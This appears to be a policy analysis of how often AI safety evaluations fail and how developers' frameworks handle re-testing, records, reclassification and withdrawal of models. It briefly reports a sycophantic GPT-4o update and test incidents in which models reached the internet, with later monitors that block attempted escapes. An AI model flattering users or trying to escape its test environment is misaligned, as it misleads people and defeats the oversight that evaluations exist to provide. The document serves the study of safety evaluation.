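To estimate how often safety evaluations fail, researchers would need to choose them without knowing which ones look weak. They could list every safety evaluation that developers, institutes and independent testers published in a given year for released models, then draw at random some evaluations of capabilities, some of safeguards and some of behaviour from each large developer. They might sample results close to a threshold more heavily, because errors matter most there, as long as they corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

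Before running any tests, the researchers would set the budget, the kinds of attackers to represent and how large a change counts as a reversal. They would publish every result, including scores that fell. They would also report changes in score separately from changes in conclusion, since a rise from 10% to 30% overturns a clearance if the threshold is 20% but not if it is 50%. A panel that had not seen the new scores could judge the original methods against what was available at the time. The 2018 study of image-recognition defences came close to one part of this design, because it covered all the defences of one type from a single conference.

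Even a large project could estimate the failure rate only roughly. If researchers re-tested 60 evaluations and overturned 12, the estimate would be 20%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Some models would no longer be available, and leaving them out could bias the result if developers tend to withdraw models that have problems. For example, if researchers selected 60 evaluations but could repeat only 45, and overturned 9 of those, the failure rate among the repeated evaluations would be 20%. The rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 15%, if all the missing evaluations would have held up, to 40%, if none would have. The sample would also exclude evaluations that companies never published.

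## Who has to repeat evaluations, and what happens when the answer changes?

Whether anyone checks an old result depends largely on what the developer has promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Current policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

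A company might re-evaluate a released model because time has passed, it has made a more capable version, testers have found better elicitation methods, or something has gone wrong. The table shows which of these reasons each document lists.

| Company | Time | More capable version | Better elicitation | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports on all public models every 3–6 months | Publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Not listed | Not listed |
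| OpenAI | Decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models | Updates the report if capabilities change materially | Not listed | Updates the report if a serious incident undermines it |
| Google | No fixed interval | Repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine the case for release | Not listed | May revise its risk assessment |

None of the three documents explicitly requires the company to retest an unchanged model with better tools. OpenAI comes closest in its separate Preparedness Framework, where it promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess, but it sets no deadline.

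### How the promises work

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports have to present evaluation results for every public model, but the policy does not require the results to be new. A report published in November could repeat a score from January. Anthropic also promises to review some earlier decisions. If it started using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since.

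OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training, new uses that increase the risk, and serious incidents. The wording is broad enough to cover a re-test that draws dangerous abilities out of an unchanged model, but someone would have to run the re-test first.

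The six-monthly check has three exceptions. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The scope of the first exception depends on what "capabilities" means. If it means what an attacker can get out of the model, a better public scaffold changes it. If it means what the developer last measured, a company could conclude that nothing has changed while outsiders get far more from the same weights.

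The check also covers only OpenAI's most capable models, so an older model can drop out of it when a better one arrives, even if millions of people still use the older one. Anthropic's reports cover every model the company offers to the public, so they don't have this gap.

Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release. After each later round of training, it does a simpler comparison using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

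Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full test. They serve much the same purpose as the safety margin m. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if rapid progress makes this buffer too small. It may also adjust a threshold that a model has already reached, provided the model is still far from the critical level and the risk looks acceptable. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means that reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily lead to stronger protection.

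Companies re-test safeguards more continuously than capabilities. Anthropic continues red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. For models that can automate AI research, it also aims to make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

### What is voluntary and what is binding

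Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to show how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding. The California act is also binding, and it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company can therefore decide what to promise about re-testing, but it isn't free to ignore that promise once it is published.

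OpenAI says that the reports it updates under the EU code also serve as its transparency reports in California, and that both sets of rules can require it to report serious incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A company whose model scored 10% on a hacking test could pass such a review even if a good re-test would produce a score of 30%, as long as it ran the original test the way it said it would.

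Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review the substance of a Risk Report. A review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They get a nearly complete copy of the report and 30 days to comment, which is about as long as METR hoped an experienced team would need for one elicitation exercise. Because the time is short and the policy does not promise access to the model, reviewers would mostly be judging Anthropic's evidence rather than producing their own.

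### The records a later tester needs

An auditor or re-tester can check an old result only if the first team kept good records. These should identify the exact model version and include the prompts, scaffold, token budget, safeguard settings, grading rules and full transcripts. Without the token budget, for example, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from longer runs.

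The test environment also needs its own record. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the prompts wrongly ruled out internet access, so a re-tester who had only the prompts would have reproduced the wrong conditions. An unintended connection can also raise a score if the model finds the answers online, or lower it if the model wastes its budget attacking the wrong target.

A 2026 opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, proposed that customers write three protections into contracts with outside testers. The proposal has no legal force.

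- The tester keeps a dated record of every run. It covers the version of the test software, the network access that was actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is.
- The tester notifies every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test.
- Customers can have the tester check their past runs against the fault and tell them which were affected.

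Contracts usually require testers to notify a customer only when something goes wrong in that customer's own project, which would not be enough for a fault in shared infrastructure. Irregular said the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same problem in one evaluation scenario. Large AI companies could learn of such a fault through their close contact with the tester, but a smaller customer might never find out that its results were unreliable.

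The right to have past runs checked would also give testers a reason to keep usable records from the start. Otherwise, according to the column, logs may have expired by the time anyone discovers the fault, or nobody may know which runs used which settings. But the proposal would not require anyone to repeat an affected evaluation, so a customer could learn that its safety result came from a faulty environment and still have to pay for a new test.

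Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take steps to prevent such faults. Testers should verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation, have the model look for ways out of it under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. Checking that tasks are solvable also keeps scores accurate, because failure on an impossible task could be mistaken for a lack of ability. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since the second may be false.

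### Responding to a worse result

A company that offers a model through its own servers can respond in several ways, the mildest of which is to strengthen the safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a plan to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks by retraining the filters, testing them against the new attack, and adjusting the model's instructions if a full repair takes too long. The company can also restrict the most dangerous functions to customers it has vetted. This suits a model with valuable legitimate uses, such as finding security flaws so that software owners can fix them.

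Reclassifying a model can trigger stricter rules. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It applied this approach to Astra in August 2026, explaining in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, meant it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Astra had not yet been released, so stronger protection would not take anything away from customers.

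Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to stop developing any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising the framework after Astra had neared that level. The old version had deliberately left the Critical safeguards unspecified, so OpenAI had to specify them at some point. But a company that writes the new rules when it already has a finished model to release has a strong commercial reason to write rules that the model can meet.

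Withdrawing a system is the most drastic response. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after real use showed that it was sycophantic, which was relatively easy because the previous version was still available. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ instead replaced their face-analysis software with more accurate versions within months of a critical audit. OpenAI decided before release to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so no customer lost access.

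After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made major changes to how they test and train models. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed them with a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and now monitors its leading models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the cyber safeguards used in its public products, so the incidents were weaker evidence that those products needed new restrictions.

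A company may also accept a worse result and carry on. When Google decides whether a dangerous ability poses an acceptable risk, it can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one does, restricting Google's model would do little good, because attackers could switch to the other one. The argument is sound for a single decision, but if every company relies on it, each can use the others' models to justify continuing to offer its own dangerous model.

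Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 did not make protection depend on competitors in this way. If the company could not immediately put required safeguards in place, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting its recommended safety standards alone, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

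### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of these responses except reclassification require control over the servers that run the model. Published weights are files that people can copy and run on their own machines without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original files, change the licence for future versions and ask other websites to stop hosting the model, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Anyone planning a crime is unlikely to delete theirs on request. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have it and can make any number of new copies.

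A developer that has released a model's weights can later release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one or strip the safeguards from the new one. Stolen weights create the same problem, so companies tighten the security around weights as models become more capable.

Re-testing an open model can still be useful. Potential targets of attacks can use the results as a warning to repair vulnerable software sooner, and the developer can use them to judge how large a margin to allow before publishing the next model.

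### Which old systems are worth testing again?

Frequent testing can make each test worse, so two thorough rounds a year could well find more than four hurried ones. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late because it used the extra time to improve its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

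Re-tests also compete with other protections for money and computing power. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Unlike a test, monitoring can catch misuse as it happens, but it can't show what a better-equipped attacker could do next month.

A simple calculation can help decide whether a re-test is worth its cost, K. Let q be the chance that it reveals a need for stronger protection, L the expected harm if that need goes unnoticed, and a the share of this harm that the company could still prevent. The re-test is worthwhile if

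q × a × L > K.

Suppose a full re-test costs $200,000 and has a 2% chance (q) of overturning the first conclusion. If the company controls the model and could prevent half the expected harm from a missed danger (L), the test pays for itself once L exceeds $20 million. For an open model, where the company might prevent only 5% of the harm, L has to exceed $200 million. OpenAI's governance framework counts $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as severe. If a missed danger created a 2% chance of such an incident, L would be at least $20 million. Apart from OpenAI's threshold, these figures are invented, and q is especially uncertain because nobody has re-tested a representative sample of evaluations. The formula also leaves out what developers learn about their methods from a re-test, which could justify testing some models they can no longer control.

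Testing only the systems still in wide use would save money, and for everyday behaviour this is reasonable. A model that encourages delusions in one conversation in 10,000 will do so about 10,000 times in 100 million conversations, but only about once in 10,000. Misuse is different, because one attacker may be enough to cause great harm, and attackers may prefer a neglected older model if its safeguards are weaker than its successor's. For dangerous capabilities, whether a model is still available is therefore a better reason to retest it than how many people use it. A company could reasonably skip an old model if a newer one is at least as capable on every dangerous task, just as easy to obtain and no better protected, since the old model would then give attackers nothing extra.

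Companies can also start with a cheap test and fully re-test only the models that it flags. OpenAI plans "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed. Suppose a company has 40 old models, a quick test costs $2,000 per model, and five models do well enough to need a full re-test at $200,000 each. The programme costs about $1.1 million, compared with $8 million for fully re-testing all 40. But if the quick test uses the same weak scaffold as the original evaluation, it will probably miss the same abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore calls for periodic "deeper dives" to validate the quick tests. In the example, the company could fully re-test a random three of the 35 models that passed the quick test, for another $600,000.
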